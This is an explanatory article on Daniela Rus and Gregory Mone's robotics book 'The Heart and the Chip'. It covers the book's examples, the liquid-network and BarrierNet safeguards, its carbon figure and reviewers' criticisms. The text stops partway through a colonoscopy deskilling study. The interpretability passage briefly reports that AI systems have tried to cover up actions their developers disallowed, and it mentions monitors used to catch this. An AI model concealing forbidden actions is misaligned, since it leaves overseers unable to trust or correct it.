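# "The Heart and the Chip" (2024) by Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone: its argument, its safeguards and its critics

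## The book's argument and its examples in medicine, the environment and work

*The Heart and the Chip: Our Bright Future with Robots* (2024) is a popular book on robotics by Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone. W. W. Norton published it in the United States on 5 March 2024 and in Britain on 22 March. Rus is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has directed its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) since 2012. She also has a commercial interest in the field. TIME's *Daniela Rus* (2026) names her as a co-founder of Liquid AI, which builds energy-efficient AI models, and Venti Technologies, which automates logistics. Mone is a science writer and former *Popular Science* editor who has written 19 books, according to Talks at Google (2025). Rus and Mone published a second book in 2024, *The Mind's Mirror*, on the risks and rewards of AI.

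Rus and Mone wrote for readers without technical training. In *Robots aren't magic, but they could give humans 'superpowers'*, an edited excerpt from the introduction, they say they want to help the reader see how people and intelligent machines differ, and why the two should work closely together. Rus is the "I" in the text.

In an August 2024 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are Robots About to Level Up?*, Rus defined robots as programmable mechanical devices that can exert forces. A robot senses the world, decides what to do and acts physically. A chatbot is at most a "software robot". A robot's body is its hardware, made up of the frame, the sensors, the actuators that move it, the on-board computer and the batteries, and its brain is the software that guides the body. Machine-learning software finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide. After scanning millions of pictures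 of trees, for example, it can recognise a tree it has never seen. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. General AI would do most of the intellectual tasks that people do, and in the excerpt Rus and Mone call it "a distant possibility".

### Hammers and superpowers

Rus and Mone begin their argument by comparing robots to hammers. Robots "aren't inherently good or bad", they write in the excerpt, and their value, like a hammer's, depends on what people choose to do with them. They argue against the popular ideas that robots have become all-powerful independent beings and that intelligent machines will one day revolt against their makers. If robots are tools, people remain responsible for them and can guide how they develop. Rus writes that, with good guidance, smart machines could improve human life as dramatically as the plow did.

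The comparison between a robot and a hammer is weak in one respect, because a robot, by Rus's own definition, takes in information and makes decisions. The owner of a robot can answer for it the way a hammer's owner can, but only if somebody understands how it decides. This helps explain why Rus so strongly emphasizes machines whose decisions people can explain, both in her research and in her interviews.

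In the excerpt, Rus and Mone credit the chip with speed in handling large volumes of data and the ability to repeat a task with great precision, and the heart with wisdom, understanding, creativity, a better grasp of uncertainty and an innate drive to care. They complain that people "manufacture tension" between the two when they could be combining them. Their main evidence is an experiment on lymph-node images in which people and software together made fewer errors than either made alone. They then describe a hypothetical rural doctor who has no time to read every new study but has such a system at hand.

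"Superpowers" is Rus's word for what the pairing could give a person. As a child she wanted to climb buildings like Spider-Man and fly like Iron Man. In the adult version, robots add to a person's strength, reach, precision and perception, and save time by doing some jobs unattended. Rus and Mone, in *Why Robots Are an Asset–Not a Threat–to Human Happiness*, their own summary of the book, supply examples at very different stages of development. Robots on Mars extend human reach to another planet, and surgical robots refine the precision of operations; both are in service. A shirt with artificial muscles that helps athletes train is something Rus is still working on. (She would like a better tennis forehand.)

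According to the summary, robots are also limited by their bodies and brains. A self-driving car cannot vacuum a carpet, and a robotic vacuum cleaner cannot win a game of chess. Rus says in interviews that a box on wheels will never climb stairs, however good its software. The body also limits the brain. Rus told the podcast of MIT CSAIL Alliances, her laboratory's industry programme, that recent large AI models need more computing power and space than a drone can provide. But a robot's body can take almost any form. Her students once built a window shade that moved with the sun, because daylight was washing out their computer screens, and the summary counts it as a robot.

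The excerpt promises these powers to "all of us", which would require robots to be affordable. In the same podcast Rus argued that robots will go from luxury to commonplace, as smartphones and colour printers did, and that the robotic vacuum cleaner has already done so. The first colour printers cost about $500,000 in the 1980s. These products did become commonplace, but the vacuum cleaner is an easy case because it moves on a flat floor and doesn't have to pick anything up. Rus also imagines a shop where a customer describes a task, such as playing with the cat during working hours, and gets a custom robot within 24 hours.

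### Medicine: the robot in a pill

The book's best-documented example is a surgical robot that the patient swallows. Sam Kean described it in *Thought Experimenter*, his review of the book for The American Scholar, and Rus has explained it at length in interviews. The engineering dates from 2016, when MIT News reported in *Ingestible origami robot* on the work of a team from MIT, the University of Sheffield and the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

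The team wanted to deal with button batteries, the small discs that power watches and toys. In the United States alone, people report about 3,500 swallowed batteries a year. Many pass through harmlessly. A battery that rests against the wall of the stomach or oesophagus, though, can drive an electric current that produces hydroxide, and the hydroxide burns the tissue. Shuhei Miyashita, the first author of the research paper, convinced Rus that the problem mattered by putting a battery on a piece of ham. Within half an hour it had sunk in. (By 2024 the ham had become a steak in Rus's telling.)

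Put together from MIT News, the interview with Quanta Magazine and the MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Method for Internal Wound Healing*, the procedure runs like this:

1. The researchers build a flat sheet from two outer layers of dried pig intestine, the material of sausage casings, with a biodegradable shrink wrap between them. Slits in the outer layers determine where the sheet will bend. Under heat the middle layer contracts, and the sheet folds itself into a small accordion with pinched corners that grip the ground.
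2. They squeeze the accordion down to the size of a pill, place it in a mould with water and freeze it. The patient swallows the ice.
3. In the stomach the ice melts and the robot unfolds.
4. The robot has no motor and no electronics, only a small permanent magnet in one of its folds. An operator steers it by changing a magnetic field outside the body. A quick rotation of the field spins the robot on the spot, while a slower one makes it pivot around one foot. By the team's calculation, 80% of its forward motion comes from feet that stick to the surface by friction and slip free when the body flexes. The other 20% comes from pushing water, as a fin does.
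5. The same magnet picks up the battery, and the operator guides robot and battery down the digestive tract. To treat a wound, the robot can carry a layer of medicine and lie on the injury until the body digests it.

The team chose sausage casing for the robot after considering about a dozen materials. The casing is softer than the Mylar used in an earlier version, but the robot needs a stiff body to move by sticking and slipping, so the team had to redesign it with fewer slits and rely on the folds for stiffness.

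As of 2024, the robot had done all of this only in a model. The researchers had measured the mechanical properties of a pig's stomach and moulded an open cross-section of stomach and oesophagus from silicone rubber to match, using water and lemon juice as the gastric fluid. The model is a reasonable test of whether the robot can unfold, crawl and grip, but it does not churn or bleed, and researchers can see the robot inside it without imaging. Rus told Quanta Magazine that her group was seeking approval for tests in living bodies. She told MIT CSAIL Alliances that these might use pigs, whose stomachs are about the size of a person's, with clinical trials on people to follow.

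The robot seems to have made little progress since. Isabelle Bousquette's *Forget Humanoids. At MIT, Worms and Turtles Are Inspiring a New Generation of Robots* (*Wall Street Journal*, May 2025) said that a person could "theoretically" eat it. A later profile of Rus, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *MIT’s AI Robotics Lab Director Is Building People-Centered Robots*, still calls it a prototype. *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize* (Gordon and Shipps, 2026) describes it as "capable of retrieving swallowed button batteries from a child's digestive tract", which is more than the silicone experiments can support.

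A different device, described in *A Pill That Prints* (2025), has gone further. It is a swallowed, magnetically steered capsule that deposits bioink, a printable material for repairing tissue. Its makers tested it in live rabbits, using X-rays to watch it. They steered it around the main landmarks of the stomach, printed a pattern on the stomach's upper wall and retrieved it. Two trials in rabbits are limited evidence, but they make the general idea of a steerable robot in a pill look sounder than it did when the book came out.

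### Medicine: robots to wear

Most of the book's other medical examples are worn on the body. According to Kean's review in The American Scholar, Rus describes a smart glove that could help an elderly woman regain the use of her hands after a stroke, so that she can write a birthday card to a grandchild. Kean approved of this use but disliked a second one, helping children learn to write. Kean writes only that the glove "could" help and mentions no trial or actual patient, so the glove should be read as an idea rather than a tested device.

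Exoskeletons are further along. Publishers Weekly's *The Heart and the Chip* quotes the book's description of suits with motorised joints that add to the wearer's strength. When MIT CSAIL Alliances asked about them, Rus talked about her father, a keen gardener who has begun to struggle with digging holes and lifting heavy things, and whose family now helps him put up fences against deer and rabbits. An exoskeleton would let him do it himself. "Exoskeleton" covers machines at several stages, and Rus distinguished between them:

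- Large suits that help construction workers move heavy pieces. Some are already products.
- Lighter, more flexible suits for people with disabilities, which Conor Walsh has pioneered at Harvard. Rus presents these as working machines but does not say whether anyone can buy one.
- Jackets and trousers with sensors and actuators in the fabric, from her own group. These are research prototypes.

Her father's case falls between the first two. The suits on sale work better on a building site than in a back garden, and he needs something closer to the clothing that is not yet a product.

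The guiding belt came out of a collaboration with the opera singer Andrea Bocelli, who is visually impaired. Rus's group adapted the approach of a self-driving car, which senses its surroundings and works out where it is safe to go, for a belt and a necklace. She said in the same interview that the system could tell the wearer about the surroundings in much more detail than a white cane can. Rus gave no measurements comparing the prototype with the cane, which is cheap, needs no charging and has been in use for much longer.

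These wearables fit the thesis better than the pill does. The gardener still decides where the fence goes and the blind wearer where to walk, while the machine supplies strength or perception that the person lacks. With the pill, the surgeon at the controls makes the decisions, and the patient only has to swallow it.

### The environment

More of the environmental examples than the medical ones are already in use, partly because watching animals is a simpler task for a robot than repairing a stomach. Rus told MIT CSAIL Alliances that conservationists use drones to monitor wildlife populations, track endangered species and map habitats.

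In an interview for the trade podcast Automated, *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), Rus described working with the whale biologist Roger Payne. For about 40 years Payne had stood on a cliff with binoculars, pencil and paper, noting which southern right whales swam past. He could tell them apart by their callosities, rough patches on the head that are unique to each animal. In 2009 Rus's group took drones to the coast of Argentina and filmed the whales from close above. The drones were research equipment, which her students had been building at the time. This may be the clearest case of augmentation that Rus has offered, because the drones gave Payne a view he could never have had from the cliff, and it took his knowledge to make sense of the pictures.

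Rus lists robots that explore the deep ocean, inspect shipwrecks and monitor life on coral reefs as machines now in use, but her own reef robot is still a prototype. Bousquette watched two students lower it into the MIT swimming pool. Called Crush, it is a mechanical sea turtle with silicone flippers and cameras for eyes. The students are struggling to keep water out of its electronics and to get its stiffness right, because a current could carry it off if it is too soft and it might damage the reef if it is too hard. Another student, Pascal Spino, has built prototypes of small spherical robots that cost under $200 each to make and can explore caves and wrecks where nobody would risk an expensive machine.

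Rus says robots already plant seeds, pull weeds, help with the harvest and milk cows on farms. In their summary of the book, Rus and Mone also hope AI will predict crop yields, monitor the soil and cut waste, and so contribute to the world's food supply. They give no figures for how much it might contribute, and the current uses of farm robots are little evidence either way.

### Work: tasks and professions

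Rus tells people who fear for their jobs that machines automate tasks, not professions. She gave Quanta Magazine the example of a man she had met at a warehouse, who spent eight hours a day picking up boxes, scanning them and putting them down somewhere else. Rus said the work was bad for his body and gave him no joy, and that a machine could do it. If robots took over routine tasks, she argued, people could spend their time on expertise, strategy and each other. Publishers Weekly quotes a similar hope from the book, that people will be free "to focus on higher-level work and interactions".

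The distinction works well for a doctor or an engineer, whose week mixes routine with judgement, but less well for the man in the warehouse. As Rus describes it, his job consists of one task, so a robot that takes over the task takes over his whole job. Whether he ends up better off depends on what his employer or the labour market offers him next.

On jobs, Rus told Quanta that automation will have an impact, that "we should all worry about that", and that any transition has painful aspects. She proposes retraining in every industry, with people studying alongside work throughout their lives. She also argued that it is easier to see which jobs will disappear than to imagine new ones, since nobody in 2000 foresaw the jobs in social media and cloud computing. The book adds figures on jobs that computers created. Her position is much more careful than Norton's promise, in its description of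 *The Heart and the Chip*, that robots "aren't going to steal our jobs".

Robots that share a workplace with people are already commercial products. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) describes machines from Robust AI that work alongside staff in warehouses and factories. Driverless vehicles from Rus's own company, Venti, have moved more than 200,000 containers in the Port of Singapore, according to TIME. Rus says that things move fairly slowly at such sites and that the surroundings are fairly simple.

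Rus told MIT CSAIL Alliances that it is easier today to send a robot to Mars than to get that robot to clear the table. This is because a robot that travels mostly has to avoid touching things, while one that clears a table has to handle everything on it, and a wine glass, a greasy plate and a half-full jug each need a different grip and force. Rus said robots still lack hands that can exert the right range of forces and torques (twisting forces), perception good enough to guide those hands, and software that can learn and plan such movements.

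As a graduate student at Cornell, Rus told Quanta Magazine, she spent a night with friends programming an industrial arm to cut a professor's birthday cake. They had planned for a soft, round sponge, but somebody brought a hard, square ice-cream cake, and the arm flailed until the professor pressed the stop button. Robots can now cut cakes of either shape, and Rus's group later built a prototype called BakeBot that read a recipe, mixed the ingredients and baked cookies. She said that chopping an onion would be harder.

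In May 2026, Rus still thought human-shaped robots were "not ready for prime time". She told Automated about one that had watered a plant slowly but well in a demonstration. When she asked it to water her friend, it got ready to pour water over his shoes. She partly blames how robots learn. A video of someone clearing a table shows where the hands go but not how hard they press. Her group therefore puts sensors on people to record their muscle activity, posture and gaze during kitchen and construction tasks, and uses the data to teach machines the same movements.

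## The dangers the book describes and the safeguards it proposes

Rus and Mone's optimism depends on people steering the robotics revolution "correctly and intelligently", as they put it in the excerpt that MIT Sloan published. In their own summary of the book, Rus and Mone describe three ways it could go:

- Engineers carry on as they are, with better robot bodies and ever larger AI models, and it works out. Some computer scientists favour this route because they think "everything is data" and a model only needs more of it. Nobody can explain why the models do what they do, but the machines perform.
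- Engineers do exactly the same and the optimists turn out to be wrong. By then people depend on a huge system that they can neither understand nor repair, and they have mountains of electronic waste as well. Rus calls this "my nightmare".
- Engineers build robots and AI as certified tools, with capabilities that people understand well and decisions that people can explain. This is the future Rus and Mone want, though they admit that such optimism "isn't very popular right now".

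Nobody could tell the good version of the large-model route from the nightmare until something broke. Rus concedes that her colleagues could be right about data, but she worries that if they are wrong, the experts may by then be like pilots who can fly by instruments but never learned the principles of flight.

These models are black boxes, meaning that people can see their outputs but cannot explain them. This concerns Rus most in safety-critical systems, whose errors can injure or kill. She told MIT CSAIL Alliances that even some of the best object-recognition systems are right only about 90% of the time, and that a self-driving car cannot rely on a system that is wrong the other 10%. That figure overstates the danger of driving, because a car's cameras photograph the same pedestrian many times and one wrong label need not lead to a driving error. When Steven Strogatz interviewed Rus for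 Quanta Magazine, he mentioned that he had just had a smooth ride through San Francisco in a driverless car. Rus replied that such cars work well, but only in special regions and circumstances.

She also worries about misuse. The superpowers that help people do good "also empower the supervillains", she told Strogatz. She worries much less about sentient machines turning on people, which she calls the "Hollywood vision" in the summary.

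### Liquid networks

Rus's laboratory has tried to reduce the black-box problem by building networks small enough for people to follow. A unit in an ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes on the result. (Rus told Quanta Magazine that the result is 0 or 1, which is a simplification, as most modern units pass on a graded number.) A unit in a liquid network does something more complicated. It has a state that changes over time, and a differential equation governs the change. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, a paper that Rus co-wrote, gave the equation as

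$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I)\right]x + f(x, I)\,A$$

Here $x$ is the unit's state, $I$ is its input, $\tau$ and $A$ are parameters, and $f$ is a small neural network. The first term pulls the state towards zero and the second pushes it towards $A$. Since $f$ appears in both, the input affects how fast the state moves as well as where it is heading. The unit's effective time constant, which measures how slowly it reacts, is $\tau/(1+\tau f)$. "Liquid" refers to the way this time constant varies. If $\tau$ is 1 second and a change in the input raises $f$ from 0 to 4, the time constant drops from 1 second to 0.2 seconds, and the unit reacts five times as fast.

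Rus says that liquid networks "continue to adapt after training", while traditional models stay frozen until the next release. The equation supports only a narrower claim, that the speed and pattern of the network's response adapt while its learned parameters stay as training left them. A liquid network in a car can react faster when the road bends, but it does not get better at handling that bend with experience.

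Hasani and colleagues also proved that a unit's state and time constant stay within finite limits however large the inputs grow. This is useful in a machine with motors because the outputs cannot grow without limit, though a steering command within the limits can still be wrong.

Rus's favourite example is a network that steers a car, with a design inspired by the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used 19 liquid neurons with 253 connections to turn 32 features of the camera image into steering commands. Rus told Quanta Magazine that a traditional solution needs tens of thousands of neurons and half a million parameters, and that nobody can relate what happens inside it to what the car does.

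The team trained the system on many hours of human driving around Boston and tried it on a real car. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the researchers could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and they found that the network focused on the kerbside and the horizon. When they added noise to the images, the liquid network handled the noise well, but an LSTM, a conventional type of network that had scored best on recorded driving, failed to drive properly.

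Because the network has so few neurons, researchers can also translate its behaviour into decision trees, which are chains of simple tests. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) did this for a similar driving network in a simulator, relating each neuron to the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane. One neuron provided finer control when the car was to the right of the centre.

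These are good results on a narrow task, staying in lane. The 19 neurons also handle only the steering. An ordinary image-processing network first turns the camera image into 32 features, and the whole system has 75,000 parameters. If Rus's figure of half a million covers the whole traditional system, hers is about one-seventh the size, a much smaller difference than 19 against tens of thousands. More importantly, the explanation covers only what happens after the image has become 32 numbers. If the image network fails to detect a cyclist, studying the 19 neurons will not reveal why.

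Liquid AI, which Rus co-founded, has developed much larger models from this line of work. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the company's LFM2 models have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. The largest therefore has over 100,000 times as many as the driving system. Such models may well be efficient, but Rus argued that the driving system was explainable because a person can study its 19 neurons one at a time, and nobody can do that with billions of parameters.

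AI companies have run into the same difficulty in trying to explain large models that already exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that for years tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained.

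Rus is right that large models are black boxes, even to the people who build them. This matters because, as Lindsey notes, AI systems have tried to cover up actions that their developers had disallowed, a danger that requires neither a supervillain nor a sentient machine. But the difficulty of explaining large models also makes the future that Rus and Mone want harder to reach. If "explainable" means that someone can fully account for how a system decides, then requiring it restricts people, for now, to small models doing narrow jobs. The alternative is to certify machines that nobody can fully explain, much as regulators approve some medicines on the strength of trials without knowing exactly how they work.

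### The safety layer

The laboratory's other safeguard, BarrierNet, is a final safety layer that corrects any output outside a region the designers have defined as safe. It does not require anyone to understand the model, and Rus told Quanta Magazine that it can be added to any model, however large. "We still don't understand how the network reached the decision," she said, but the decision is safe "according to task specifications".

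*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), which Rus also co-authored, describes the method. The designers express safety as a quantity that must never fall below zero, such as the spare distance between a car and an obstacle. The layer limits how fast that quantity may shrink, and the limit tightens as the quantity approaches zero. At each time step the layer solves a small optimisation problem. In the simplest case, it finds the permitted command closest to the network's original command.

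In a simplified example with invented numbers, a car is 20 m from an obstacle and must keep 5 m clear, so it has 15 m to spare. The rule limits its speed, in metres per second, to half the spare distance in metres.

- **At 20 m**, the cap is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 m/s. If the network asks for 12 m/s, the layer reduces it to 7.5. If the network asks for 6 m/s, the layer leaves the command alone.
- **At 10 m**, the car has 5 m to spare and the cap is 2.5 m/s.
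- **At 5 m**, the cap is zero.

As long as the car obeys the cap, it slows down as it gets closer and never enters the last 5 m. (A real car cannot change speed instantly, so the layer has to control its acceleration instead. Xiao and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the rule for this.)

Now suppose the sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 8 m. When the car is 12 m away, the cap should be 3.5 m/s, but the sensor reads 20 m and the layer allows 7.5 m/s. If the error persists, the layer will not stop the car until the sensor reads 5 m, and by then the car will have hit the obstacle, even though the arithmetic is correct at every step. If the sensor misses the obstacle altogether, the layer has no speed limit to enforce.

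The guarantee fails just as easily if the "safe" region is badly specified. Suppose the designers measure the 5 m from the centre of a parked lorry whose tail extends 6 m from that point towards the car. The car can then hit the lorry while staying inside the region.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the proof relies on several assumptions. The designers must know the equations that govern the vehicle's motion. The vehicle must start in a safe state, so the layer cannot prevent a crash if the car detects an obstacle too late to brake. Information about obstacles comes from outside the layer, and if the raw input is a camera image, another network has to track them. The designers must also fix the number of safety constraints before training, although the number of hazards on a road keeps changing.

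Within those assumptions the method did well, though only in simulations. In one, the researchers trained a robot to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 6 m and then made the obstacle bigger. With an ordinary network, the robot kept to its old path and hit the obstacle, but with BarrierNet it avoided the collision. In another, cars merging into a lane had to stay 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. When the cars in the training examples drove right at that limit, the gap could dip slightly below it, because BarrierNet checks only at intervals.

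Safety layers can also have side effects. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, warned that when a separate filter corrects a controller's outputs, the corrections can be "myopic with unpredictable long-term effects". A swerve that avoids one obstacle may leave a car badly placed for the next. Like BarrierNet, their method trains the network and the safety layer together, and it performed better than a separate filter in their simulations. The warning therefore applies mostly to the more convenient approach of adding a safety layer to a finished model.

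This works best where designers can express safety in numbers, such as distance from an obstacle. It would be much harder to define a safe region that rules out pouring water over a friend's shoes but still lets the robot water the plants.

### The carbon figure

The book also considers environmental harm. Publishers Weekly reports that Rus and Mone cite a 2019 study for the claim that training the average deep-learning model emits as much carbon dioxide as the "lifetime emissions of five cars". The word "average" is wrong, though it may be the reviewer's and not the book's.

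The figure comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They estimated that one project emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is indeed about five times their estimate of 126,000 pounds for a car over its lifetime, fuel included. But the project was a neural architecture search, an automated test of many possible designs for a language model. They estimated that training one such model once, without the search, emitted 192 pounds, about a tenth of one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco. Their other estimates for single training runs ranged from 26 to 1,438 pounds.

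Even for the search, the estimate was much too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which drew on Google's own measurements, put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes instead of 284, or about 6% of one car's lifetime emissions. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search used full-sized tasks, but it used small stand-ins to save time and money. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google, whose data centres were more efficient.

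The same paper estimated 552 tonnes for training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, which is equal to the lifetime emissions of nearly ten cars. The five-cars claim was badly wrong about ordinary models in 2019, but within a year it was too low for the largest ones.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that good practice could cut the energy used in training by up to 100 times, and that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted it. Data centres' electricity use has nevertheless kept growing, reaching about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). This total includes ordinary computing and the running of finished models, so it does not refute a forecast about training, but it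 suggests that the emissions of one training run are no longer the most useful measure.

### Oaths, renewable power and laws

Rus and Mone would address the carbon problem by encouraging developers "to draw power only from renewable resources", as quoted in Publishers Weekly. This would help only if it led someone to generate more renewable power. Strubell and colleagues argued that the supply is limited and that the energy might be better used to heat a family's home. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* counters that buyers like Google pay for new solar and wind capacity, and that developers can choose where to train. Electricity at Google's Taiwan data centre produced about three times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as at its North Carolina one. The counterargument is sound for a company that finances new capacity, but a developer who only buys existing renewable power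 leaves dirtier power for everyone else.

Rus and Mone also want developers to take a version of the Hippocratic oath. Publishers Weekly found this proposal inadequate, as it did the one on renewables. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but most software developers need no licence, so breaking the oath would have few consequences for them. People who want to use robots to do harm would presumably not take it. According to Kean's review in The American Scholar, Rus also urges her colleagues to consult science-fiction writers about what could go wrong with advanced robots. This is easy to do and might turn up dangers that engineers would miss, but somebody would still have to act on them.

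The retraining that Rus recommends would help people who lose their jobs, but it would not prevent misuse. For that she looks to the law. In the Quanta Magazine interview, she asked what incentives, laws and regulations would keep the supervillains from gaining power, but she did not answer the question. Technical safeguards cannot solve this problem. A safety layer protects against a network's mistakes, but a criminal who controls the robot's software can delete the layer or redefine the safe region.

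## How reviewers judged the book and its optimism

Most reviewers liked *The Heart and the Chip*. Those with doubts accepted that Rus knows her field and questioned her optimism.

John Keogh's Booklist review, which he reposted as John the Librarian's *Book Review* (2024), was the warmest. He calls the book's picture of people and robots working together "a compelling vision" and raises no objections. Two editors and a biology student from Indiana reviewed the book for American Biology Teacher in March 2024 and called it "an extraordinary resource for young dreamers, inventors, and scientists". The book is for lay readers, so the student's approval is some evidence that it suits its audience.

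*Science* and *Nature* both reviewed the book, but the available extracts are too short to show what either reviewer thought of the argument. Norton quotes one sentence from Valerie Thompson's review in *Science*, which says that Rus asks how robots and AI might support "human flourishing" without "minimizing the serious concerns" about them. Norton's page for the paperback leaves out the part about concerns. Norton quotes one word, "Engaging", from Andrew Robinson's review in *Nature*. MIT News quotes a sentence from Robinson's review, but it only describes what the book is about.

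Kirkus Reviews called the book "authoritative" and noted that Rus is careful to address the limitations of robots. In the book, Rus describes herself as perhaps "a dreamer, an algorithm-infused utopian", and Kirkus thought it was too early to tell whether such exuberant optimism was justified.

Publishers Weekly was more critical. Its reviewer found the oath and the appeal for renewable power inadequate and complained of "more speculation than actual science", but ended by calling the book "a stimulating glimpse into what the future might hold". Norton's page for the paperback quotes that last phrase but neither complaint. The charge of speculation is fair for the fridge that throws out expired food and the two-armed robot that does yard work, but less so for surgical robots, which hospitals already use.

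In The American Scholar, Sam Kean, who has written seven science books, made the most detailed case against the book. He enjoyed much of it, especially the tour of Rus's laboratory, which he compared to the gadget workshop in the James Bond films. He thought other parts read like "a fleshed-out PowerPoint presentation". He doubted that all the jobs computers created were good, and he found Rus "blithe" about several dangers. By the end he was nervous about whether her vision would come true.

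The critical record therefore consists of only one essay and one sentence in a trade magazine. No other reviewer is known to have made Kean's objections, so they have to be judged on their merits.

### The trolley problem

Kean criticises Rus's response to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for several people and a bystander can divert it towards someone else. His version has three old people on one track and one young person on the other. A self-driving car might face a similar choice. According to Kean, Rus answers that engineers need not bother with such hard questions, because advanced sensors will let cars spot danger and brake in time to save everyone. Kean objects that she never mentions that the sensors or brakes might fail. He was all the more annoyed because her next paragraph stresses the need "to think thoroughly and creatively" about what could go wrong.

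Rus's answer addresses how often a car will face such a choice, but not what it should do then. The answer is reasonable on the first point, since a car that notices a pedestrian sooner will less often have to choose whom to hit. But even with perfect sensors, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop after it brakes, if it slows by 7 metres per second every second. If a child runs out from behind a van 10 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time, although nothing has failed.

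Rus has been franker about sensors in interviews. She told MIT CSAIL Alliances that they are "not so good in rain, and in snow", and that a car cannot make sense of chaotic city traffic fast enough. On an empty desert road, she said, robot cars "will do just fine". Her best reply to Kean is therefore to keep the cars out of places where their sensors are likely to fail. This would make the dilemmas even rarer, but brake failure could still cause one.

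The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017), granted that trolley cases look unrealistic and may be very rare. He argued that carmakers need an answer anyway, because the software must have some general principle for weighing risks. A car overtaking a cyclist needs such a principle even if nobody gets hurt, because giving the cyclist more room moves the car closer to oncoming traffic. Better sensors will measure both gaps more accurately, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the risk.

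There are several candidates for the principle. Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, said in 2016 that the company's future cars would put the person inside first. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* proposes a rule based on the legal duty of care that a driver owes to every other road user. If somebody runs a red light, the car must do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them, but it must not involve anyone else in the collision. Such a car would not swerve into one bystander to spare three people who had stepped into its path, and it would have no reason to compare their ages. The rule helps less in the case Kean raises, where the car's brakes fail, because everyone in its way may have been obeying the law.

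Rus has shown some interest in this second question outside the book. In a comment to the *Financial Times*, which MIT News quotes, she welcomed a new framework as a "potential path" towards cars with "an awareness of differing levels of vulnerability among road users". But to use that awareness, a car needs a rule for how much more protection to give a pedestrian than a passenger behind an airbag. Choosing that rule is a hard question of the kind Kean says the book dismisses.

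### Icarus and the Sorcerer's Apprentice

Kean also thinks Rus entirely misses the point of two well-known stories. In the Greek myth, Daedalus makes wings of feathers and wax for himself and his son Icarus, who flies too near the sun and falls to his death when the wax melts. Rus treats it as an inspiring tale, writing that she always enjoyed the part where Daedalus builds the wings and preferred to ignore the fall. In Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him, falls asleep and wakes to a flood that he doesn't know how to stop. Rus calls this "more of a programming glitch than a real concern".

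Rus is right about what went wrong with the broom. It does what Mickey told it to do, and he never told it when to stop. But a glitch is a real concern if the machine can flood a building while the only person in charge is asleep. Rus knows this from experience. The cake-cutting arm at Cornell did little harm because a professor was there to stop it. She told Quanta Magazine that she learned from the episode how much more demanding the physical world is than the digital one.

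Rus gave a better answer to Kean's worry in *Do robots have a bright future in public health?*, an interview with Adams (2024). She described a German system for spinal surgery, in which a misplaced screw can damage a nerve. Software proposes where the screws should go, the surgeon corrects the plan, and a robot inserts the screws while the surgeon supervises. She would not let a robot decide on its own whether to cut. "I wouldn't yield that level of control to machines," she said.

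The Icarus story would have supported Rus's argument better if she had not left out Icarus's fall. Daedalus's wings worked, and in the usual telling he warned his son not to fly too high. The story is about someone who ignored the limits of a good tool, which is close to what Rus and Mone say about hammers.

### The child's glove and the loss of skill

Rus suggests adapting the smart glove for children who are learning to write, so that it controls their hands. Kean called this idea "dreadful", because muscles and nerves need training and "failing and flailing are integral parts of learning". He argued that adults also gain discipline and exercise from chores such as raking leaves and shovelling snow, and he suspected that people whom robots free from this work will lie on the couch instead of running marathons.

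Rus has at least a partial reply on chores, since the exoskeleton she imagines for her father would keep him active in his garden. She also told MIT CSAIL Alliances that she imagines a "cute robot" helping a child with French drills or multiplication tables, which the child would still have to practice. That example doesn't address a glove that moves the child's fingers, for which the best evidence is indirect and comes from people who use AI for other kinds of work.

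In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before the introduction and three months after. They measured how often a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

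The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. When they had the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than they had done without it a few months earlier.

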